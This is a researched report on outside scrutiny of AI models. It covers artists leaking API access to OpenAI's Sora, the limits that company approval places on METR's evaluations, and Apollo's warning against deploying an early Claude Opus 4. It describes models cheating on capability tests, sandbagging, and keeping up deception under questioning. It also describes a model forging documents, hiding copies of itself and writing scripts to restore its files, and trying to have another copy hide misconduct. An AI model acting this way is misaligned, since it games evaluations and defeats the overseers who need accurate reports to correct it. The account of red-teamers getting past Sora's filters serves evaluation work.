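OpenAI said in the system card that it was designing ways for the app to describe faces without identifying people by name, because such descriptions could benefit blind and partially sighted users.

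## The Sora leak by early-access artists in November 2024

Unlike Mosen with Be My AI, some of the artists who tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, felt they could not share their experience freely. On 26 November 2024, a group of them protested by letting anyone on the internet use it.

OpenAI had first shown Sora in February 2024. The model turns a written description of a scene into a video by starting with noise, like television static, and removing it over many steps. OpenAI published clips but did not release the model. Kevin Weil, its chief product officer, said on Reddit that the company still had to improve the model, deal with safety and impersonation, and find enough computing power, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked*.

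### What the artists had agreed to

In the meantime, OpenAI gave visual artists, designers and film-makers free access to Sora. Over nine months, more than 300 people in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). That is an average of roughly 1,600 requests each, so at least some of them knew the model very well.

The artists' contracts are not public, and the testers' accounts of them differ. The protesters wrote that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. Another tester recalled in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024) that he was free to publish what he made as long as he respected intellectual property rights. OpenAI may have offered people different terms, or he may have thought the approval too much of a formality to mention. At least one tester, the musician André Allen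 Anjos, had an NDA.

OpenAI had good reasons to review clips before artists posted them. A realistic video of a politician could mislead people, and a video of a famous cartoon character could bring a lawsuit. But a company with this power can also hold back clips that make its product look bad, without viewers knowing. The film-maker Patrick Cederberg had to generate hundreds of clips to get a usable one, because Sora struggled to keep characters and objects consistent. Anyone who saw only the usable clip would have thought the model much better than it was. These failures were public knowledge before the leak, so OpenAI's control was not complete.

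### Three hours on Hugging Face

The group called itself "Sora PR Puppets". It built a simple web page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and demonstrations, and connected the page to Sora's API.

A company that offers a model through an API gives each authorised user a token, a secret string of characters that works like a password. The user's software sends the token with every request, and the company's servers check it before running the model. The group's page attached its own tokens, presumably from the early-access programme, to each visitor's prompt, so OpenAI's servers generated the video as if an invited artist had asked for it.

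The group was therefore lending out its access to Sora and never had a copy of the model. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, explained that the artists had shared only a way to use Sora, although Artnet reported that they had leaked its code. OpenAI kept the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so it could end the leak within hours. It could not have taken back weights that strangers had downloaded.

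Visitors could make clips of up to 10 seconds in high definition, and a long queue soon formed. The page had stopped working by 12:01 p.m. Eastern time. According to the group, OpenAI shut out all the early testers after three hours, including those not involved in the protest. OpenAI confirmed to Goldman that it had temporarily paused access while it investigated. Jake Elwes, an artist who had helped organise the protest letter, wrote in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024) that visitors had made 217 videos by then.

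### The letter and its signatories

The group posted the letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, beside the tool. In it, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI would hold a competition to choose a few artists whose films would be screened. The artists considered this reward tiny compared with the publicity OpenAI would get. The Domus writer, who entered the competition, put the prizes at around $1,500.

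The artists also objected to having to get OpenAI's approval for their videos. OpenAI had invited them as testers, red-teamers and creative partners, but they believed it was using them for "art washing", by which they meant borrowing their reputations to persuade the world that Sora was useful to artists. They were not against making art with AI, and they recommended several open-source video generators that no company could stop them from using as they liked.

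It is unclear how many of the protesters had tested Sora. The letter ends with 17 named artists and groups, followed by an unstated number of "other anonymous Sora testers". Latin Times counted 19 signatories and reported OpenAI's claim that not all of them had been in the programme. Data Phoenix wrote that at least two members of the group had been in it. The number could be from a handful to more than 20, and even 20 would be less than 7% of the artists with access.

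A day later, Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) put the number of signatures at more than 600 and described the signatories as artists. But the letter was open to any reader who agreed with it and wanted to sign. The later signatures show that many people sympathised with the protesters, but they aren't further evidence of how OpenAI treated its testers.

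### OpenAI's reply and the testers who disagreed

OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. It said hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on, and promised to keep supporting them through grants and events. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the artists' only duties were to use Sora "responsibly" and not to share confidential details during development, but did not explain what counted as responsible or confidential.

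OpenAI's published statement did not fully answer the letter. The artists had complained that OpenAI profited from work it did not pay for, not that it forced them to work. OpenAI's system card, published two weeks later, shows that the work was useful. For example, OpenAI drew on data from the artists' sessions when it wrote prompts to test Sora's safeguards. OpenAI also did not deny in its statement that it approved videos before artists shared them.

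Some other testers sided with OpenAI. Anjos said the protesters did not speak for most artists in the programme, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. He said most were excited to be involved, but his NDA limited what else he could tell the *Washington Post*, as Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024) notes. This favourable account therefore came from someone who was not free to describe everything he had seen.

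The Domus writer gave a fuller defence of the early-access arrangement. He shared many of the letter's views and wanted all generative AI to be open source, but he thought the arrangement was more than fair. He could use a remarkable tool for free months before other professionals, with no duty to report bugs or promote it. OpenAI also paid for him to travel and show his work, which was valuable publicity for someone who was not famous. He pointed out that the protesters had enjoyed the same benefits for months and had walked out only weeks before the release.

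He had an obvious interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI, but his article criticises Sora's price and filters and suggests that artists should ask OpenAI to keep its technology from the military. His account and the letter are compatible on most points. Both describe unpaid artists who received access and exposure, but they disagree about whether that was enough.

### What the public learned

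The leak publicised the programme's terms and some participants' anger, but it did not reveal a failure of the model. The letter does not mention a dangerous video, a broken safeguard or a warning that OpenAI ignored. Its only criticism of Sora itself is a vague remark about "how the tool is shaping up".

Elwes later called the scheme "safety taped" and full of legal and creative limitations, which suggests that the artists may have thought OpenAI had restricted Sora too much. That complaint is almost the opposite of discovering that Sora was unsafe. They may have been right. The Domus writer also found that some filters blocked harmless images, and OpenAI found a similar problem in its own tests. One filter, which was supposed to reject realistic pictures of children but allow cartoons and drawings of them, wrongly flagged 323 of the 1,050 fictional children in the test.

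The leak gave outsiders some early information about the product. Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the code of the group's web page, found signs that Sora came in several versions and that this one was probably a "turbo" variant, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). He also found preset visual styles. OpenAI announced Sora Turbo 13 days after the leak.

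The leak was a protest against providing free publicity for OpenAI, but it ended up providing some. Visitors mostly wanted to see how good the videos were, and one told others on X to try the tool before it disappeared and called the results "incredible".

Three hours was also too short for the visitors to test Sora's safeguards properly. They made 217 clips, while OpenAI's red-teamers tested more than 15,000. Neither TechCrunch nor The Decoder reported that a visitor had produced anything dangerous, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because few visitors may have tried to defeat them.

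The leak also could not settle the main controversy about Sora, which concerned the videos OpenAI had trained it on. In March 2024, Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, had said she was not sure whether they included videos from YouTube. The artists and the visitors to the group's page could not see the training data, because they could only enter prompts into the finished model. OpenAI later wrote in its system card that Sora's publicly available training data came mostly from standard datasets and web crawls, which left open whether YouTube videos were included.

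### The risks OpenAI described in December

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December and published its system card the same day. The card describes far more of the model's failures than the leak had revealed. Red-teamers in nine countries had been testing Sora since September, and they found that prompts set in a hospital or a fantasy world made it more likely to produce sexual videos. OpenAI then added further safeguards. Testers also got past the filters by using metaphors, or by taking the most worrying clip they could produce and making it more extreme with Sora's editing tools.

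OpenAI was most concerned about fake videos of real people, sexual content and deception, especially about elections. It limited Sora to adults and let only a small group of testers upload pictures of people. In OpenAI's own tests, the safeguards stopped 97.59% of about 200 attempts to make nude or suggestive videos, so around five got through.

The system card names 20 red-teamers, none of whom signed the letter by name. OpenAI thanks its "Alpha artists" separately, as a group. The artists say OpenAI had promised to make them red-teamers too, but it seems to have used them mainly to learn what creative professionals wanted.

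Some of what the artists wanted made Sora's videos harder to recognise as fakes. They complained that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without one, though it kept hidden data identifying the source. They also valued being able to animate a photograph of a real person, a feature OpenAI considered too risky to give everyone. OpenAI learned from the artists that it would have to be more flexible about sensitive subjects than it was with ChatGPT.

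These were reasonable requests from people trying to make films, but they show that artists with early access are better placed to notice excessive censorship than to protect the public from deepfakes. A person whose face appears in a fake video has different interests from the artist who made it, and would probably not have been invited to the programme.

The system card is still OpenAI's own account. OpenAI does not mention the protest in the passage on what it learned from the artists, and readers cannot tell whether any tester had advised against the release. The company did state, as it had with GPT-4, that taking part in testing did not mean endorsing its plans.

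### Leaking a tool to make a point

Unlike an ordinary complaint, a protest leak lets people check part of it for themselves. PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) reports that OpenAI would not confirm to The Verge that the leak was genuine, but anyone who reached the front of the queue could see that the tool worked. The videos also reached the public without OpenAI's approval, a requirement the group had complained about.

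The leak also drew attention to the protest, since a letter about unpaid testing would probably have received much less coverage without a famous unreleased product attached. The *Washington Post* called the protest unusual because companies tightly control what early testers reveal and harsh criticism rarely becomes public.

Giving people access to a tool lets them check only what they can see by using it. The visitors could not verify that OpenAI approved every clip or that it had promised the artists a different role. A copy of the contract would have been much better evidence for both claims, and publishing it would not have let strangers use Sora.

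Leaking access is an even worse way to expose a dangerous model. Suppose a tester discovered that Sora would make convincing fake videos of a candidate confessing to a crime. Opening the tool to everyone would help people make such videos, when one clearly labelled clip and a description of the problem would be enough to warn the public. Leaking access does the least harm when the model poses no serious danger.

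A leak can also affect testers who took no part in it. OpenAI cut off some 300 artists because of what a small group had done, and a developer that fears another leak may give outsiders less access or watch them more closely. The interruption apparently did not end OpenAI's formal red-teaming, which the company says continued into December.

The TechRadar opinion piece *The OpenAI Sora protest is just a taste of what's coming* predicted more protests like this one in 2025. Such a protest would probably work only once, because the developer can cancel the tokens and choose its next testers more carefully.

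### What happened to the leakers and to Sora

Elwes wrote that the leakers had decided to "burn their tokens", giving up their access to Sora and to any future OpenAI projects. This made them unlike the companies and reviewers who keep quiet in the hope of another invitation, though losing Sora mattered less because they had already used it for months and its release was close. Breaking an NDA can bring a lawsuit, and some signed with their names, which made them easy to find. Others, including a "hacktivist" who had helped organise the letter, stayed anonymous. The group refused to tell Artnet whether it feared repercussions.

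*OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (Associated Press, 2024) reports that OpenAI again relied on a small invited group of early testers at the December release, this time for the most sensitive feature, making videos of people. In its reply to the protest, OpenAI had promised artists more grants and events, but it had not promised to pay them for testing or to stop requiring its approval for what they shared.

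The public found the more serious problems with Sora after it became widely available. In autumn 2025, OpenAI launched a more powerful model, Sora 2, with a social media app for sharing the videos. OpenAI initially limited invitations and restricted uploads showing realistic people, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. Users still made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI later considered disrespectful. The company stopped them from recreating King after his daughter Bernice objected, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. In November, the campaign group Public Citizen accused OpenAI in a letter of a "reckless disregard" for product safety and for people's rights to their own likeness, according to Fortune (2025). Bernice King and Public Citizen could see the problems without early access because the videos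 were already circulating.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. It wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world, now to help build robots. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the API, which the protesters had used, to close on 24 September.

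## METR's reports on OpenAI models, subject to OpenAI's approval

METR has tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4. Unlike the artists who leaked access to Sora, who gave up any chance of working with OpenAI again, METR has kept its access by accepting conditions, including OpenAI's right to approve some of its reports. METR states those conditions at the top of the reports, so readers can compare what OpenAI could have blocked with what METR published.

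METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their models. It grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and became independent in December 2023. Almost all its money comes from donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies let it use their models extensively for free. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that donors had committed about $71 million over six months. OpenAI therefore has little power over METR's income, but it decides whether METR gets access to its next model before the public release.

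### What OpenAI let METR see

METR published its report on GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used an AI system to search GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on tests. Deliberate underperformance seemed unlikely, but the search found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about matters METR could not check from outside, such as how the company had trained the model.

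METR concluded that GPT-5 and modestly improved versions of it were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or operating beyond human control. But Beth Barnes, who leads METR, told Transformer in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that the world was not on track to "safely handle" the models that would come in the next couple of years. Her agreement with OpenAI evidently allowed her to make general criticisms.

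For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model released that November, METR tested two checkpoints and could read some of the model's reasoning. OpenAI answered the checklist again, and METR published a summary of the answers. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities, that it had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these answers were true without verifying them.

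METR estimated an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, and considered that limit too low for a catastrophe. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the limit, which METR said made it more confident. Readers can't see this information, so they have to trust METR's judgment that it was reassuring, and METR itself has to rely on OpenAI for its accuracy.

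Access was broader for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR got the final model, its raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also shared its own test scores and described incidents where the model had misbehaved inside the company. Outside testers could hardly have discovered those incidents themselves.

### The note on independence

All three reports carry a "Note on independence". In the two later ones, METR says that it worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

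In a footnote, METR says it had the same informal understanding with OpenAI as with Anthropic, that the company's review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions, main points or tone, or to make any other change it considered problematic. OpenAI may still have asked for small changes that METR thought harmless.

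Legally, however, METR writes that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Few organisations would print such a warning above their own findings, and it makes METR's account of the review easier to believe.

Whether OpenAI can block a METR conclusion depends on where the evidence came from. METR can freely publish anything that rests only on information that is now public, so once a model is on sale, it can rerun its programming tests and report the scores. It needs OpenAI's approval to publish conclusions based on OpenAI's internal incidents, which are the evidence outsiders are least able to gather themselves. If METR had decided from those incidents that GPT-5.6 Sol was too deceptive to release, OpenAI could have stopped it from saying so.

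It is also hard to explain why the communications team took part if the review was meant only to protect secrets. Such a team mainly looks after a company's reputation, and lawyers and engineers can spot confidential details. But the team may have just been coordinating the report with the launch, and METR's assurance about tone suggests that the team did not soften the text.

A note of this kind can describe only a report that appeared, though nothing suggests that OpenAI has blocked one entirely.

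### What METR left out of the GPT-5 report

A METR employee, Lucas Sato, listed the redactions from the GPT-5 report in a discussion on LessWrong. METR had removed the details and exact wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

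There are innocent reasons for all three. OpenAI's answers could describe its training methods, for instance, and a competitor could learn from long stretches of the model's reasoning.

Other researchers might still have used the extracts to check METR's interpretation, because such reasoning can be hard to read. METR printed two short passages in its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In one, the model worries about "code illusions", a phrase with no obvious meaning. The other comes from a simulation in which the model could leave an executive to die by cancelling an emergency call. The model considers this in broken half-sentences before deciding against it, and it didn't cancel the call in any of 10 runs. Readers who have only a few lines of such text must rely on METR's judgement of what the model was thinking.

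The missing context about the interim report also matters because METR sent that report to OpenAI six days before the launch, which makes it evidence of what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-5. METR's assurance covers only the effect on METR's own conclusions, so the public cannot learn from it how OpenAI responded to the draft.

### Judging someone else's redactions

The roles were reversed in METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, where METR judged the deletions Anthropic had made from its own text. Anthropic asked METR to consider how much was missing, whether the reasons given for the deletions were sound, whether the deletions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them were relevant to METR's disagreements with the report.

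METR found the deletions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic at least summarise the evidence it had removed that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The final version states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power it had used, but omits the number.

This arrangement is better for readers than the one for GPT-5, where Sato described the redactions only in a short list on a forum. It still depends on the reviewer's judgement and on the company showing the reviewer everything relevant.

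A year later, METR had deeper access to Anthropic but could publish much less of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

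Readers of that assessment can see the gaps but cannot check the reasoning that fills them. Anthropic's concern about competitors is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company automates its research could show rivals how to do it. But that evidence would also help the public decide whether the research is becoming dangerous, and METR says much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

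### How METR measures a model's abilities

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which describes how long a task a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a human expert time *t*, the model's estimated chance of success is roughly:

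P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, so METR expected it to succeed half the time on tasks that would take an expert that long. At 80% reliability, its horizon was only about 30 minutes.

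The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it, since models are usually several times faster than people. It applies mainly to tidy, self-contained software tasks. A model with a time horizon of eight hours may not be able to do a day's work in an ordinary job, where people rely on what they already know about their colleagues and projects.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

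METR's tests assume that a model solves tasks honestly, but GPT-5.6 Sol often did not. METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

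The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Cheating had affected the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max much less. METR confirmed 14 cases in 385 runs, and counting them as successes raised the estimate from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success multiplied the estimate by more than 20. METR needs long tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Few such failures remain if cheating counts as success, so METR has to extend the curve far past the longest tasks in the test. Discarding the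 cheating instead leaves no data for several of those tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It had already warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Because its direct measurement had failed, METR relied more heavily on information from the company it was assessing.

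METR also reported that the model concealed misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misconduct. OpenAI approved a report containing all of this, which is good evidence that its review did not remove everything embarrassing.

METR nevertheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the misconduct. It thought this meant the company would probably also catch more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It could not settle this question with ordinary pre-release testing, because that would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

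The argument is reasonable, but it is also an interpretation OpenAI would have been happy to approve. A less sympathetic evaluator could have put more weight on OpenAI's release of a model that cheated and tried to cover up misconduct. METR says the review did not influence its conclusions, but readers cannot independently confirm this.

### How long testers get

A developer can also limit what outsiders find by giving them little time. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers of o3 had less than a week, and METR said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple tools.

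METR's dated account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how little of a testing period may be usable. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

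METR therefore had 10 days between receiving the first checkpoint and submitting a draft, but only two days after it heard about the bug. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. In theory, the roughly 1,000 runs need only a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspected cheating by hand.

METR's access to the model's reasoning was also limited. OpenAI did not offer a version that both showed the reasoning and came with a promise not to keep METR's data. METR needs that promise from outside suppliers when it runs its private tasks, which may explain why it examined the reasoning in only 81 runs. It found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming, but called its evidence weak.

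Testing periods just before a release may not have become longer. METR (2026) had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra the same month. Evaluators also learn less in two weeks as models improve, because they need longer and harder tasks to find the models' limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the abilities of public models were getting harder to measure.

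As of late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was the latest OpenAI model with an evaluation report listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The list has no report on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, but this does not imply that OpenAI refused access, because METR says it cannot test every model. METR has also moved towards longer studies inside AI companies. That autumn, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

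### Depending on the next invitation

METR defends accepting approval in exchange for access to sensitive information, and considers it very reasonable for developers to check that an evaluator does not accidentally publish their secrets. It also argues that evaluators and companies can learn to work together through informal pilots before taking on the extra friction of formal oversight. Its June 2026 report supports this defence, because METR could not have described OpenAI's internal incidents if OpenAI had not shared them.

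The obvious objection is that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to examine its next model. METR has supplied the best evidence for this, in an account of work that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly do so on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

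METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions. It let each company leave the project silently at any time before the company approved the use of its non-public information, so the public might never have known that the company had taken part. METR objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities, although customers and regulators might have found them useful. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

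Careful researchers often leave out claims they cannot defend, but METR gave this example when explaining how relationships had influenced the report. This suggests that it might have published some of the same claims about a company it did not need a relationship with. METR stands by its conclusions, but one reader of the summary objected that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

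METR is better placed than most evaluators to resist this pressure. It has plenty of money from other sources and works with several developers, so it could survive losing one. It has also criticised companies on important points. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it the access it needed for the assessment published that November.

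However, a company can tolerate criticism of its arguments because it can publish a better argument and still release the model. Like the 2025 review for Anthropic, METR's three reports on OpenAI models reached reassuring conclusions about the main dangers, so METR has not yet tested the relationship by advising OpenAI to cancel a launch.

If anything, Anthropic had more direct control over the text about Claude Opus 5.5. METR drafted a summary for the system card, and Anthropic could review and edit it. METR signed off on the final wording, so it could presumably have withheld its name, but readers cannot see which sentences Anthropic changed.

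### Working inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would become "embedded" assessors, with access to some of the internal material that OpenAI's researchers use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for METR, under which it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can sample checkpoints and training records, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI also intends METR to retest the company's monitoring systems.

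Apollo's terms with OpenAI turn part of METR's old informal understanding into a stated rule. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo can publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. If METR has the same rights, it will no longer have to rely on OpenAI's goodwill to report an unwelcome conclusion.

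Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The confirmation rule protects the company from office gossip, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of a true account that only its staff could give.

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation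 with an employee the company has not approved in advance, so an employee who wants to tell Apollo about a hidden problem may first have to let OpenAI know that they are talking. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond those already approved and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

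## Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the advice when it released the finished model that May. By contrast, none of METR's published reports on OpenAI's models advised the company to hold one back.

Apollo tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that the people in charge do not share. In a typical scenario, the model's instructions give it a goal, such as spreading renewable energy. The model then learns that the company running it wants something else or plans to replace it. Apollo records whether the model works against the company, for example by copying itself to another server or deliberately failing a test.

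### What Apollo found

Anthropic hired Apollo to look for blind spots in Anthropic's own testing. According to the summary in Anthropic's system card, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any leading model Apollo had studied. When Apollo questioned it about its actions, it sometimes kept up the deception. It could also do badly on purpose to avoid having its abilities removed.

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, published after the release, describes the evaluators' most extreme example. The snapshot was trying to make a fictional farming company keep an animal welfare policy. It forged a ten-year commitment to the policy that carried false signatures from regulators and shareholders and set $5 billion in penalties for breaking it. It also drafted a press release, hid copies of a model and wrote programs to restore its files if anyone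 deleted them.

The plan would probably have failed even in this simple test, because the snapshot had misconfigured one of the programs. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, and found it less able than two earlier Claude models to sabotage other AI systems. But the snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

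### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen, and called the increase in this behavior since its previous model "highly concerning". It attributed most of the problem to excessive obedience. The snapshot would follow almost any order in its system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before users talk to it.

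In Anthropic's own simulations, a system prompt could get early snapshots to shop on criminal markets. They ordered fentanyl and stolen identities, and one searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. When Anthropic told them to run a medical advice app that sold sham products, they complied almost every time.

While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left a dataset out of fine-tuning, a late stage of training. No other fine-tuning dataset contained examples of harmful system prompts. Anthropic restored the dataset but did not think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several other changes to its training methods. It reported that the final model very rarely obeyed harmful system prompts.

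Anthropic also found that an early checkpoint sometimes behaved as if it were the AI in published experiments on deceptive AI. The training data included about 150,000 transcripts from those experiments, without the instructions explaining that the situations were fictional. Anthropic largely removed this behaviour with further training, and thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model more broadly.

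Anthropic also had some fair criticisms of Apollo's tests. Most of them told the model to pursue its goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary instruction to be helpful and honest. Some details were obviously artificial, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." A model might behave better with real customers, although businesses sometimes write careless instructions.

### The final version

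Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without results from the same tests on the final model. It acknowledged this in the system card but said it believed the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models in such scenarios. It based this partly on an automated audit in which an AI agent plays a person and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

One reader who liked the system card overall wrote that it was "a strange choice" for Anthropic to hire Apollo, receive such a warning and not hire it again for the final evaluations. The reader was commenting on Lovely's (2025) *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article about a different promise by the company. Anthropic does not appear to have replied to this point.

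Apollo may have run short of time. The documents the snapshot forged are dated 29 April 2025, less than a month before the release. Apollo automatically gives its scenarios believable dates, so the date is only a rough guide to when it did the work. But Apollo already had the tests, and running them on a new version would presumably have taken less effort than designing them.

Apollo did run the tests once the model was public. It used two main settings, one of which pushed the model much harder to pursue its goal.

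| Setting | What the model was told | Change from the snapshot to the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong nudge | Its goal, and that nothing else matters | Less scheming in four tasks and more in three; no significant change overall |
| No nudge | Its goal only, or in one task no goal at all | Less scheming in five tasks and more in one; overall rate roughly halved |

Anthropic's assurance was therefore only partly right. Without a nudge, the released model schemed much less than the snapshot, but still more than any of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. When Apollo nudged the models strongly, it could not measure an overall improvement. Anthropic had compared the model with "other deployed models", which could include competitors' models. Apollo found that more capable models from Google and OpenAI also tended to scheme more.

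The results also don't fully fit Anthropic's explanation. If the snapshot had schemed mainly because it obeyed instructions too readily, the fix should have helped most when the instructions were most insistent. The fix may instead have taught the model to refuse obviously harmful orders, and an order to promote renewable energy above all else isn't obviously harmful. Anthropic had said that obedience explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely".

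### Apollo's second thoughts

After the release, Apollo said it was still unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had worried that the snapshot schemed even without being nudged to and seemed more determined than any earlier model. But it did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what safeguards Anthropic would add before release. Apollo also found it hard to predict from artificial scenarios how a model would treat real users.

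An evaluator that knew about the missing dataset could have given much more useful advice. Apollo could see that the snapshot deceived people, but only Anthropic could check the training records for the cause.

Apollo called its advice a "soft recommendation" to investigate and do more safety training before deploying the snapshot. It said people had sometimes misunderstood the statement, and it offered wording that it thought would have been more accurate. In the new wording, Apollo warned that everyday users were likely to experience some deception, and recommended that Anthropic find out why the model schemed, especially without a nudge, and train it further before deploying it internally or externally.

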